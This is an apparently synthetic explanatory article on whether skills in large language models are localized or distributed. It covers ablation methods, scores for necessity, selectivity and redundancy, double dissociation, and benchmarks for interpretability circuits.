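# Localized versus distributed capabilities in large language models

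## Capabilities and the parts of a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary (a word or a fragment of one) is to come next. After training on an enormous body of text, a single network can add numbers, write Python and hold a conversation in German. Developers don't assign these skills to particular parts of the network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, observe that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers therefore need experiments to find out whether the skills end up in separate parts. Arithmetic may depend on a small set of parts that German hardly needs, in which case somebody could disable those parts and keep the German. Or the two may depend on largely the same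 parts, in which case nobody could remove arithmetic this way without damaging the German. Researchers have reported evidence for both possibilities, sometimes from models of the same family and nearly the same size.

### What counts as a capability

A capability, or skill, is something a model can do across many inputs, and researchers measure it by the model's accuracy on one or more test sets. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model can do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They add that nobody can test such a claim without first choosing a set of queries and a rule for what counts as success. This choice is easy for two-digit addition, where each query is a pair of numbers and the model succeeds if it outputs their sum, but "mathematical reasoning" has no such obvious test. In their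 example, testing someone on Yuan vases shows whether they can spot forged Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike.

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish stored facts from skills. A model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" has retrieved one association, but they describe a skill such as code generation as needing coordinated computation across several parts of the model. Earlier researchers had traced individual facts to particular layers and neurons. This does not show that skills are localized too, since a network could store each fact in one place and still spread its reasoning throughout. Facts and skills also overlap, as in a word problem about two dozen eggs, which requires both arithmetic and the fact that a dozen is twelve.

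A benchmark, a public test set that developers use to compare models, may not test what its name suggests. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) addresses this problem with a term psychologists developed for personality tests, construct validity, which means that a test measures what its designers meant it to measure. One check is whether scores on the test correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities, and only with those. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) separates capabilities from benchmark scores in a statistical model, which infers the capabilities as hidden variables from a large collection of benchmark results. The inferred capabilities predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the usual scaling-law models did.

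Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, tried to take benchmarks apart by damaging models. They defined ten abilities, quantitative reasoning and long-term knowledge recall among them, and generated 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. For every ability they estimated how strongly the model's error on those questions depends on each weight in its MLP blocks (a kind of part described below). They then set the top 1.024% of these weights to zero and ran the damaged model on ten ordinary benchmarks. Their score is the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that disappears:

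impact = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance accuracy)

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters (learned numbers), every benchmark drew on several abilities. GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, depended most on knowledge recall and on understanding the relations between entities in a text, and only moderately on quantitative reasoning. Zeroing the quantitative-reasoning weights reduced the model's GSM8K accuracy from 77.3% to 74.2%, a relative drop of about 4%. Zeroing the weights for recalling details from a passage instead reduced it to 73.5%, a relative drop of about 5%.

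These differences are small, and the method is somewhat circular as evidence about localization. It infers which abilities a benchmark tests from weights that supposedly belong to one ability, but researchers dispute whether any weights do. Still, it seems right to warn that a researcher who looks for the "maths part" of a model with GSM8K alone may instead find the part that handles word problems. It is safer to check a candidate part on a second test of the same skill in a different format, as Bair and colleagues do when they look for maths-related parts with GSM8K and then test them on plain arithmetic.

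### Inside a transformer

Almost every current large language model is a transformer, a stack of layers that all have the same internal plan. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that typically runs to a few thousand entries. That vector starts what researchers call the residual stream: a running total, one for each token position, to which every part of the model adds its output. In a slightly simplified version of the notation that Barez and colleagues use, a layer does this to the stream h:

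h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn stands for the attention stage and MLP for "multi-layer perceptron"; the equations leave out a step that rescales the vectors. The final vector equals the initial token vector plus the sum of everything the parts added in all the layers. The model then converts that vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

Because of this running total, a part in layer 3 can directly affect a part in layer 20, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) explains. A researcher can also remove one part's contribution from the sum, but this changes what every later part computes, because each receives an altered stream.

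The attention stage consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, and it is the only place where information moves between token positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every position up to that one. Positions whose keys match the query better get larger weights. The head then multiplies each position's value vector by its weight and adds up the results. A final matrix transforms this sum, which is then added to the residual stream. In "Anna lost her keys because she", for example, a head could bring information about "Anna" to the position of "she".

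An MLP block works on each position by itself:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned constants, and σ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector between the two matrices is much longer than the residual stream, and each of its entries is a neuron. Each neuron has a row of W₁, which determines how strongly it responds to the current stream, and a column of W₂, which is the direction it adds to the stream when active. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes these row and column pairs as the keys and values of a dictionary. In Barez and colleagues' rough description, attention heads mostly move and combine information across positions, while MLP blocks often transform it and supply facts. Many recent models use variants of this block, and mixture-of-experts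 models split it into many experts, only a few of which process any given token.

A model's components are its attention heads and whole MLP blocks. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads (32 in each of its 32 layers) and 32 MLP blocks, for a total of 1,056 components. In the smaller models of their main experiments, Li and Subramani count between 234 components (Gemma 2 2B) and 1,188 (Qwen3 4B), but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. An MLP block is therefore a very large component. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks make up only about 4% of the components, but each contains thousands of neurons.

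Researchers test what a part does mainly by ablation, which means setting its output to zero or to a replacement value and observing what changes. A circuit is a small subgraph of the model's units that researchers think produces one behaviour. A feature is a pattern in the model's internal activity, often a direction in the space of possible activation vectors, that corresponds to a concept such as "this text is in French" and changes the model's behaviour when strengthened or suppressed.

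Features need not line up with neurons, and a model may have far more features than neurons. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has neurons, so one neuron serves several unrelated features. For example, if two features are zero on most texts and positive on a few, a model can keep both in a single number by storing the first minus the second. A positive value means the first feature is present, and a negative value means the second is. This fails only on the rare texts where both are present. According to Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a readout with a ReLU recovers two such features almost perfectly as they become rarer, while any linear readout leaves at least half of the variance of each unexplained. Elhage, Hume and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), demonstrated superposition in small ReLU networks but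 said it was very unclear what would carry over to real ones. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large models. Researchers keep finding neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but Shi and colleagues point out that such neurons also arise when the features do not overlap but lie at an angle to the neurons.

### Separable modules or shared machinery

Bair and colleagues defend a version of the view that a language model is a collection of separable modules. They find that disabling as few as five attention heads can lower performance on one skill by up to 60% while leaving unrelated skills largely intact, and they conclude that transformers organize capabilities modularly. The model did poorly when they kept those heads and disabled most of the others, so they do not claim that the heads are sufficient for the skill on their own.

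In the distributed view, most parts of a model contribute to most skills, and a skill is a way of using these shared parts. Li and Subramani found that disabling another task's circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks generally harms performance on a task about as much as disabling the task's own circuit. Their circuits of individual neurons behaved quite differently, so the study does not fully support either view.

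There are theoretical reasons to expect either localized or distributed capabilities. If the training data contain many tasks that recombine the same operations, such as copying a name or comparing two quantities, a network that learns each operation once and reuses it needs less capacity than one that learns every combination separately. It should also handle new combinations better. Varied training may therefore favour reusable modules. Limited width, however, favours distributed capabilities. A model that has more features to represent than neurons must let the features overlap, and if two skills use different features in the same MLP block, both depend on that block.

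Both arguments are weaker than they look. The first concerns modules for operations, which are not the same as skills. If arithmetic and German both need the copying module, removing it damages both, and an experiment that only compares the damage will suggest shared machinery even though the network is perfectly modular. Li and Subramani raise the possibility that the overlap they found reflects reusable operations, which might even help models generalize. The argument from width mainly concerns how many features a layer can store, but a skill also requires computing with those features. Shi and colleagues report that for some families of simple logical tasks, a fixed-depth network that can compute every task in the family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers. Computation may therefore leave less room for overlap than the storage figures suggest.

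A dangerous skill would be fairly easy to remove from a model if it had its own parts, but if it shared them with other capabilities, removing it would damage those as well. Model editing, in which researchers change selected weights to alter a fact or a behaviour, faces the same difficulty, and Li and Subramani warn that an edit to one weight matrix may disturb whatever else that matrix supports. Barez and colleagues note that interventions on a mechanism can fail even when experiments have confirmed its causal role, for example because other parts of the network may compensate.

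Whether capabilities are localized or distributed also bears on the theoretical prediction that diverse training yields networks that decompose into parts. Finding skills that have their own attention heads would support this prediction less than it might seem, because the expected parts are operations that many skills reuse. For the same reason, finding two skills that fail together would not refute it.

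### Which models researchers have studied

Most of the experiments use small open models, whose developers publish the weights. Bair and colleagues worked with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Li and Subramani used Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. They also used a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to follow circuits through training. Kim and colleagues used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

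One reason is the amount of computation required. The simplest search is to disable each attention head in turn, run the whole test each time, select the head that mattered most, and repeat. Finding five of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B this way takes 5,120 evaluations of the model. Bair and colleagues devised a method that needs up to 50 times fewer evaluations, but each one still takes more computation as models grow.

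Outside researchers often cannot disable a head in a closed model, because doing so requires running the network and altering its computation midway, and commercial developers often provide access only through a web application or a programming interface. Harding and Sharadin point out that this kind of access can also add content filters and prompts that the user does not see. Outsiders can measure what a closed frontier model gets right, but they cannot determine which of its parts an answer depended on. Public knowledge of how these models work internally comes mainly from papers by the companies that built them.

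## Five meanings of "localized"

When researchers write that a skill is localized in one part of a model, they may mean that no other part contributes to the skill, or that this part has no other function. Psychologists who study brain injuries have long distinguished these claims. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) gives the example of the temporal lobes, whose injury impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. One can ask whether other areas also contribute to this ability and, separately, whether the temporal lobes also serve touch or hearing.

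Researchers need finer distinctions for experiments on language models because they can remove any combination of parts, including everything except the part they are studying. A part can have any of five properties: necessity, selectivity, sufficiency, consistency and lack of redundancy.

### The five properties

In the formulas below, acc(T, S) is the model's accuracy on task T after a researcher removes the set of parts S, and acc(T, none) is the accuracy of the intact model. The damage is then

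drop(T, S) = acc(T, none) − acc(T, S)

A part is necessary for a skill if removing it lowers accuracy by more than removing a comparable random part R does. Almost any removal costs the model some capacity, so Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a random set that has the same size and the same mix of attention heads and MLP blocks:

necessity = [acc(T, R) − acc(T, S)] / acc(T, none)

A value near 0 means S matters no more than a random set, and a value near 1 means the model loses nearly everything without S but almost nothing without R.

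A part is selective if removing it harms the skill much more than it harms other skills:

selectivity = drop(T, S) − the largest drop(U, S) on any other task U

*Uncovering Separable and Composable Skill Mechanisms in Vision-Language Models* (Li and Li, 2026) uses nearly this formula for models that answer questions about images, after correcting each effect for the effect of random heads. It subtracts the largest effect on any other skill rather than the average. This matters because a part whose removal destroys arithmetic and French but spares eight other skills would look quite selective if the average were used.

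A part is sufficient if it still performs the skill when the researcher removes everything else:

sufficiency = acc(T, all but S) / acc(T, none)

This test is harsh if taken literally, because a handful of heads cannot produce text on their own. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) therefore allows the researcher to add the part to a minimal working network. One candidate for that network is a subnetwork that predicts each token from only the token before it. In GPT-2 large, such a subnetwork needs only about 0.1% of the roughly 708 million weights searched.

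Consistency means that the same part matters across different examples of the skill. A researcher can divide the test into equal groups of questions T₁, T₂ and so on, for example by wording or by the size of the numbers, and compare the least affected group with the whole test:

consistency = the smallest drop(Tᵢ, S) / drop(T, S)

The value is 1 if losing the part lowers accuracy equally for every group, and 0 if it does not lower accuracy at all for some group. Li and Subramani measure consistency without using accuracies. They search for the important units separately on each of 1,000 examples, then compute what share of each example's important units recur in at least half of the examples.

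Answer formats are one source of inconsistency. Li and Li point out that disrupting a head that outputs the letter A makes a model fail multiple-choice questions whose answer is A, which a researcher could mistake for a failure to count. They vary the answer format and the image style, and give low scores to heads that matter in only one form.

Finally, a skill is redundant if more than one part can do the same work. For a part S and another part S′:

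redundancy = drop(T, S and S′) − drop(T, S) − drop(T, S′)

If the two parts contribute independently, their drops roughly add up and the result is near zero. A large positive value means each part can compensate for the loss of the other. The value can also be negative when both parts belong to one chain, because breaking a chain twice does little more harm than breaking it once. To show that S has no backup, a researcher would have to rule out a large positive value for every possible S′, which may consist of many parts. Llama-3.1-8B, with its 1,056 components, already has 557,040 pairs of components, and nobody could test all the larger combinations.

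### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model answers 80% of arithmetic questions and 80% of French questions correctly, and guessing would score about 0% on either. A researcher removes different parts of the model and measures both skills again.

| Removed | Arithmetic | French |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% |
| A random part of comparable size | 79% | 79% |
| P | 10% | 10% |
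| A | 30% | 79% |
| B | 80% | 80% |
| B2 | 80% | 80% |
| B and B2 | not tested | 20% |
| Everything except A | 0% | not tested |

P is necessary for arithmetic, with a score of (79 − 10) / 80 = 0.86, and equally necessary for French. Its selectivity is 70 − 70 = 0. A researcher who tested only arithmetic might call P an "arithmetic part", although every answer could require it.

A is also necessary for arithmetic, with a score of 0.61, and it is selective, because removing it lowers arithmetic accuracy by 50 points and French by only 1. But it is not sufficient, since the model answers nothing correctly when only A remains. We can't tell from the totals whether A is consistent. If half the arithmetic questions are additions and half are subtractions, accuracy could fall to 30% because both types fell to 30%, or because additions fell to 5% and subtractions only to 55%. In the second case,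 consistency is 25 / 50 = 0.5, and it would be more accurate to call A an addition part.

B is not necessary on its own, since removing it does no harm. The redundancy of B and B2 is 60 − 0 − 0 = 60 points, because B2 takes over when B is missing. Together they are necessary for French, with a necessity score of 0.74. Nobody has tested arithmetic without the pair, so we don't yet know whether it is selective.

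### Sparsity, modularity and activity

A part is sparse if it contains few of the model's units, and this is separate from all five properties. *Bigram Subnetworks* notes that the whole model is necessary and sufficient for everything it does, yet the whole model is not sparse. The tiny subnetworks that predict each token from the one before it are sparse, but removing them drastically harms the model's predictions in general, so they are hardly selective. A sparse part may also contain units it does not need. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) could delete 20% of the connections in two published circuits with little effect on how well the circuits approximated the model.

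Modularity describes a whole system. In the everyday sense that Davies starts from, a stereo is modular because each component makes a somewhat independent contribution. The invented model has a selective part, A, for arithmetic, but it isn't modular, because both skills collapse without P. Researchers disagree about what else the word implies. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, suggests avoiding it altogether, noting that the philosopher Jerry Fodor's modules are innate and hard-wired, while the psychologist Max Coltheart's definition requires neither.

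A unit may also be active mainly on one kind of text without mattering for the skill. If a neuron responds to French sentences but later layers make no use of its output, removing it changes nothing. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) identifies layers, heads and neurons that seem to specialize in recalling facts or in reasoning, then disables them and measures the damage to check whether they matter for those skills.

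### Double dissociation

Removing A hurts arithmetic far more than French, but this may be only because arithmetic is harder. If both skills use the same machinery and arithmetic needs it to work more precisely, moderate damage will ruin arithmetic first.

*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) provides such a case in models trained with a separate memory. The models needed the memory both to recall single facts and to answer new questions that combine two facts, but combining facts was more fragile. Deleting 25% of the memory's parameters left recall at 99.7% but reduced accuracy on the new questions from 80.7% to 52.4%. Deleting 75% reduced recall too, to 11.6%. A researcher who had only tried the 25% deletion might have concluded that the deleted weights were responsible for combining facts.

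In 1955, the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a remedy he called double dissociation. One injury impairs skill X and spares skill Y, while an injury somewhere else impairs Y and spares X. If X were merely harder than Y, no injury should impair Y and leave X intact.

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* reports this pattern. Disabling the recall circuit reduced recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%, disabling the reasoning circuit reduced recall by 3% and reasoning by 14%, and random removals of equal size reduced each by 2%. The effects were clearly selective but modest, so most of each skill survived the loss of its supposed circuit. The invented example does not include the arithmetic score without B and B2. If that score stayed near 80%, A and this pair would form a double dissociation.

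Davies, following the psychologist Tim Shallice, recommends comparing the two injuries on the same task. Comparing the two tasks after each injury can easily mislead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that mild damage to one shared part leaves arithmetic at 75% and French at 50%, and that severe damage to the same part leaves them at 10% and 25%. Arithmetic scores higher after the mild damage and French after the severe damage, although only one part is involved. But the severe damage is worse for both skills, so a single part can explain the results. It could not explain them if one injury were worse for arithmetic and the other worse for French.

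Li and Subramani, for example, compare the damage to a task from removing its own circuit with the damage from removing other tasks' circuits. The average gap was at most about 5 points for circuits of heads and MLP blocks, but more than 25 points for circuits of neurons.

Even a double dissociation that survives this check does not prove that the skills use separate parts. Davies describes the argument as an inference to the best explanation, which a better explanation can overturn. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) offered one, based on a network that read 40 words and had ten units in each hidden layer. Removing connections between the letters and the first hidden layer mainly harmed abstract words, and removing connections to the units that cleaned up a word's meaning mainly harmed concrete ones. Yet both kinds of word used both sets of connections, to different degrees.

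Chance can also produce double dissociations. Bullinaria found that in networks with few hidden units, single units could act as modules and create double dissociations that disappeared in larger networks. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, attribute the apparent double dissociations in their network to the tails of a bell curve. Among many injuries to one undivided network, a few will happen to impair one skill more, and a few the other. Anyone who searches a thousand attention heads for the one whose removal has the most lopsided effect runs this risk, and should at least confirm the result on questions not used in the search.

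### From "removal destroys the skill" to "the skill is located there"

Suppose that removing a part destroys a skill. To conclude that the skill is located in that part, one needs four further premises:

1. The drop is real.
2. The drop is selective.
3. The drop is not an artefact of the removal.
4. Nothing else does the work.

A measured drop in accuracy may be due to chance if the test is short. With 200 questions, the number Li and Subramani use, an accuracy near 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points. The drop must also exceed what random removals cause.

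Whether a drop is selective depends on which other skills the researcher tests. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* describes an experiment in which researchers removed transistors one at a time from a chip that ran video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped every game, but some removals stopped only one game. The researchers argue that calling one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be grossly misleading, because the transistors implement simple functions, such as addition, that belong to no particular game. If they had tested more games, they would probably have found that many of these transistors mattered for several.

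Removing part of a model can also disrupt the layers after it, because they receive activity unlike any that occurred in training. The model may then fail for reasons unrelated to what that part does. Psychologists face the same problem with patients, and Davies describes their usual assumption that an injury can remove components of the mind but cannot add new ones.

*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) examines how well language models predict human brain activity after some of their parameters are removed. Removing a core set of parameters made the models far worse at predicting text in general, so their poorer match to the brain might partly reflect a general breakdown. The paper suggests removing different amounts, and comparing removals that harm general text prediction equally. This comparison seems especially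 useful for localization, because if two removals harm general prediction equally but only one destroys arithmetic, general damage cannot fully explain the loss of arithmetic.

The hardest premise to establish is that no other part of the model performs the computation. Shi and colleagues devised a strict test for circuits. After they remove a circuit, the remaining model's scores should be statistically independent of the intact model's scores. If the damaged model still tends to do better on the questions where the intact model did better, some of the relevant computation has survived. They tested two circuits that programmers had written by hand and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. Both hand-written circuits passed, but the only found circuit that passed was one for continuing repeated text. None of the four found circuits matched the intact model's performance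 when run alone.

Barez and colleagues likewise report that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and they attribute this to distributed representations and redundant pathways. Claiming only that a skill depends on a part would often be safer. In the invented example, too, one could say only that arithmetic depends on A, since A performs no arithmetic alone.

### Does the label name one skill?

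"Reasoning" may be several skills rather than one. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) divides the abilities of language models into 14 domains and 91 subskills. These come from research on human cognition, not from the architecture of the models, so a network need not divide its work the same way. If a label covers five equally common skills and each has its own part, removing one part lowers the model's accuracy on the label by at most a fifth. A researcher looking for a single reasoning part would see only that drop and might conclude that reasoning is distributed, even though each of the five skills is localized.

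An experiment could distinguish these possibilities. The researcher splits the label into narrower skills and uses half of the questions to search for the parts of the model behind each one. The researcher then removes each set of parts in turn and measures all the narrower skills on the other half. If the label lumps separate skills together, the results should show double dissociations, where, for example, one removal harms addition but spares subtraction and another does the reverse. If the skill is distributed, each removal should harm the narrower skills about equally, and other reasonable ways of splitting the label should give the same result.

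Researchers should choose the split before looking at the results. Otherwise they can keep dividing until every removal looks selective, if necessary by treating each question as its own skill. Testing on new questions guards against this, because a part that matters for only one question will fail the consistency test.

A part may instead serve an operation that several skills share. For instance, a part that compares quantities should matter for some arithmetic and for deciding which of two years came first, but not for naming capital cities. Researchers can write down such predictions and then remove the part to test them.

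Li and Li test how skills combine by using questions that need two at once, such as how many apples are to the left of a box, which requires counting and judging position. They remove the counting heads and the position heads separately, then both sets together, and measure the drop in performance each time. They then subtract the larger of the two separate drops from the joint drop. A positive result suggests that the two sets contribute different things to the answer, unless the extra drop comes merely from removing more heads.

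## Ways of removing a component

A drop in accuracy after an ablation may be an artefact of the removal, and the risk depends on what the researcher puts in the missing part's place. Removing an attention head means replacing its output, because later layers read a sum to which every head contributes some value, even if that value is zero. Each kind of ablation therefore compares the intact model with a different altered version of it.

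### Four replacement values

Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. It measures how the model would perform if the head added nothing to the residual stream.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of texts. This tests how well the model performs when the component's output no longer depends on the input. The average keeps any part of the output that is the same for every text in the set.

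Activation patching, also called resample ablation, replaces a head's output with the output the same head produced on another text. This shows what the model would do if only that head had read the other text. A common test case is indirect object identification, in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure with three runs. The researcher runs the model on the original text, then on a corrupted text (for example, one with the names swapped), and then on one of the two texts again with one component's activation taken from the other run. Putting a corrupted activation into the original run tests whether the component is necessary, while putting an original activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the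 answer. This is a weaker kind of sufficiency than performing the skill alone, because the rest of the model is still running.

The second text largely determines what the experiment measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) points out that if that text contains a random new name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one, rather than producing the right name. A suitable second text may also be hard to find. Two addition problems make a natural pair, but it is hard to think of a text that differs from a Python program only in not requiring the ability to program.

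Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed a fourth value. They replace the output with the constant that does the least damage:

a\* = the constant a that minimizes the average loss(model with the head set to a, intact model)

The loss measures how far the predictions move from those of the intact model. Optimal ablation measures how well the model could do on the task without any information from this head about the particular input. Li and Janson want to separate two kinds of harm. Deletion removes information that later layers need, while spoofing inserts false or inconsistent information that disrupts their computation. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than a\*, the best single replacement, because the average damage from random replacements can't be lower than the damage from the best one. Any extra damage from using zeros, means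 or values from random texts must therefore come from spoofing.

### A head that outputs 4 or 6

Suppose a head outputs a single number, which is 4 on half of the texts and 6 on the other half. The only information in the output is whether it is 4 or 6. Zeroing the output shifts it by 4 or 6, but replacing it with its mean of 5 shifts it by only 1. Patching in the output from a random text shifts it by 0 half of the time and by 2 the other half.

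If the damage grows with the square of the shift, the average damage is 26 for zeroing, 2 for patching and 1 for the mean. Zeroing here mostly measures the loss of the constant 5 that later layers adapted to during training, which accounts for 25 of the 26 points. A head that output 5 on every text would still score 25 under zero ablation, even though its output carries no information about the text.

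The optimal constant in this example is also 5, but in a real network it often differs from the mean, because later layers are more complex and may respond oddly to a mean value they never received in training. Li and Janson measured the differences for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 17.7% as much as random patching and 33.0% as much as using the mean. The methods rank in the same order as in the example.

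The methods also rank components differently. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one produced by patching in activations from closely matched texts. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation and 0.825 for mean ablation, but only 0.590 for zeroing.

In optimal ablation, the researcher fits the replacement constant to the task, so it can preserve whatever all examples of the task have in common. Fitting a separate constant for each of hundreds of removed components begins to resemble a small amount of training. The method also takes a lot of compute, and Mueller and colleagues found it intractable for their larger models. Still, a performance drop under optimal ablation is better evidence that a component is necessary than an equal drop from zeroing.

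### Zero and mean ablation of the same head

In 2026 an independent experimenter looked for the attention head responsible for one feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. It came from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features out of many, in this case about 16,000. The experimenter used 2,000 test sequences in which two tokens, A and B, appear together and A then appears again, so the model should predict B.

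In one experiment, zero ablation suggested a simple circuit of one head and one feature, but mean ablation did not. Zeroing head 3 reduced the feature's activity by 57%, while zeroing head 6 reduced it by only 12%. Replacing head 3's output with its mean raised the feature's activity by 7%, and mean ablation of any single head in the layer changed it by no more than about 14%.

The experimenter concluded that zeroing had given the later computation a value it never received in training. This is plausible, but the mean is also flawed because it was taken over the same test sequences. All of them repeat a token, so if head 3 signals repetition, its mean may contain part of that signal and keep the feature active. An average over texts without repetition would better test whether head 3 drives the feature.

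The experimenter also disabled features directly. Removing the five features most associated with the repetition task lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, from about 58%. Removing the top 50 lowered it by 10.1 points, and removing 50 random features lowered it by less than 1. Removing the most damaging single head lowered it by about 6.6 points. Copying a repeated token therefore seems to depend on many features, since removing the top five had only about a quarter of the effect of removing the top 50. The size of the effect is uncertain, because removing the top 50 features of each of two retrained autoencoders lowered accuracy by 18.8 and 12.2 points. All of these results concern one layer of one model.

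### Scoring every unit at once

Exact patching takes a separate run of the model for every unit and every pair of texts, which is impractical for hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

score(c) = (a_c(x′) − a_c(x)) · ∂L/∂a_c

Here x is the original text, x′ is the other text, and a_c is the activation of unit c. L is a measure of the answer, such as the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The gradient ∂L/∂a_c is the rate at which L changes as the activation changes, and the formula multiplies it by the difference in activation between the two texts. The researcher runs the model once on each text, then makes one backward pass, which computes the gradients for all units together.

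Attribution patching assumes that L changes linearly with a component's output. Suppose L equals a head's output up to 5 and stays at 5 for larger outputs. If the head outputs 6 on the original text and 4 on the other text, patching lowers L from 5 to 4, a true effect of −1. But the gradient at 6 is zero, so attribution patching scores the head 0.

EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several blends of the two texts. The method can also score edges, which are connections between two units. To make the blends, the researcher combines the two texts' token vectors in different proportions, typically five. If the head's output moves evenly in the example, its values for the five blends are 4, 4.4, 4.8, 5.2 and 5.6. The gradients are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.6, so the estimated effect is −2 × 0.6 = −1.2. This is much closer to −1, but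 takes about five times as many gradient computations.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single backward pass but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that divides a network's output among the units that contributed to it, one layer at a time. For a nonlinear function, the coefficient is the ratio of output to input rather than the slope. In the example, this ratio is 5/6, which gives an estimate of about −1.7. The estimate is too large, but the head no longer seems irrelevant. RelP also treats the attention weights and rescaling factors as fixed, and halves the credit where a layer multiplies two signals.

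Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with exact patching on 100 pairs of texts for indirect object identification, in eight models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. This supports RelP as a fast substitute for patching, but its results also depend on the chosen pair of texts, as patching's do. EAP-IG and RelP often select quite different circuits, so a good approximation on one task does not show which units matter.

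All of these scores, including those from exact patching, concern one unit at a time, so redundant heads may all receive low scores.

### Random controls

A drop in accuracy is weak evidence that the removed components are necessary unless it is compared with the drops from removing random sets of the same size, preferably several. If disabling 70 components lowers arithmetic accuracy by 40 points, but disabling random sets of 70 lowers it by 5 to 45 points, the 40-point drop is not unusual.

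Li and Subramani draw their controls from outside the circuit and match them to it in size and in the mix of heads and MLP blocks. A full match is impossible for addition in Llama-3.2-3B, because the circuit that EAP-IG selects contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks and leaves none for the control. The necessity score for that circuit therefore can't separate the importance of these particular components from the effect of losing every MLP block.

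Random control heads can match the tested heads in number and type but still differ in the size of the vectors they usually add to the residual stream. Zeroing a head with a larger output causes a larger shift, so that head may look more important than a random one even if it carries no information about the task. Researchers could also match the typical size of the outputs, or use mean ablation for both sets.

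### From fragile scores to a shared benchmark

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two tested their circuits in the same way. It also retested a published GPT-2 circuit for indirect object identification. The circuit's discoverers had removed everything outside it and reported that it preserved 87% of the model's preference for the right name. That score changed when Miller and colleagues removed connections instead of whole components, replaced activations with those from another prompt instead of with averages, or removed activity at every token position. In the version that best fitted the original hypothesis, the median score was well above 100%.

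Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every text. The connection is part of the circuit when tested by zeroing, which destroys this information, but not when tested by patching, which replaces it with identical information. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once they defined "correct" with the same kind of ablation that the searches used.

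A circuit's score can also be too high if a researcher selects particular connections but tests the circuit with all outgoing connections of the selected components intact. Bayat Makou and colleagues later found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points in Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, fixed many of these choices. It supplies the pairs of texts for four tasks, compares every method with random circuits, and keeps a private test set. Including a whole component counts as including all its outgoing connections. For a circuit C, the benchmark computes

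f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where m is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the answer to the paired text, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything patched. A value of 1 means the circuit has the same preference as the full model. One of the two final scores is the average distance of f from 1 over many circuit sizes, so 0 is perfect and researchers cannot simply report their best size. On arithmetic in Llama-3.1 8B, random circuits scored 0.75 and EAP-IG scored 0.00 to two decimals.

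EAP-IG did best on average. Exact patching of each connection sometimes did much worse. On indirect object identification in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, it scored 0.49 and EAP-IG scored 0.02 (lower is better). Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for the exact method, which is slow, or that effects measured one connection at a time may poorly predict the effect of removing many.

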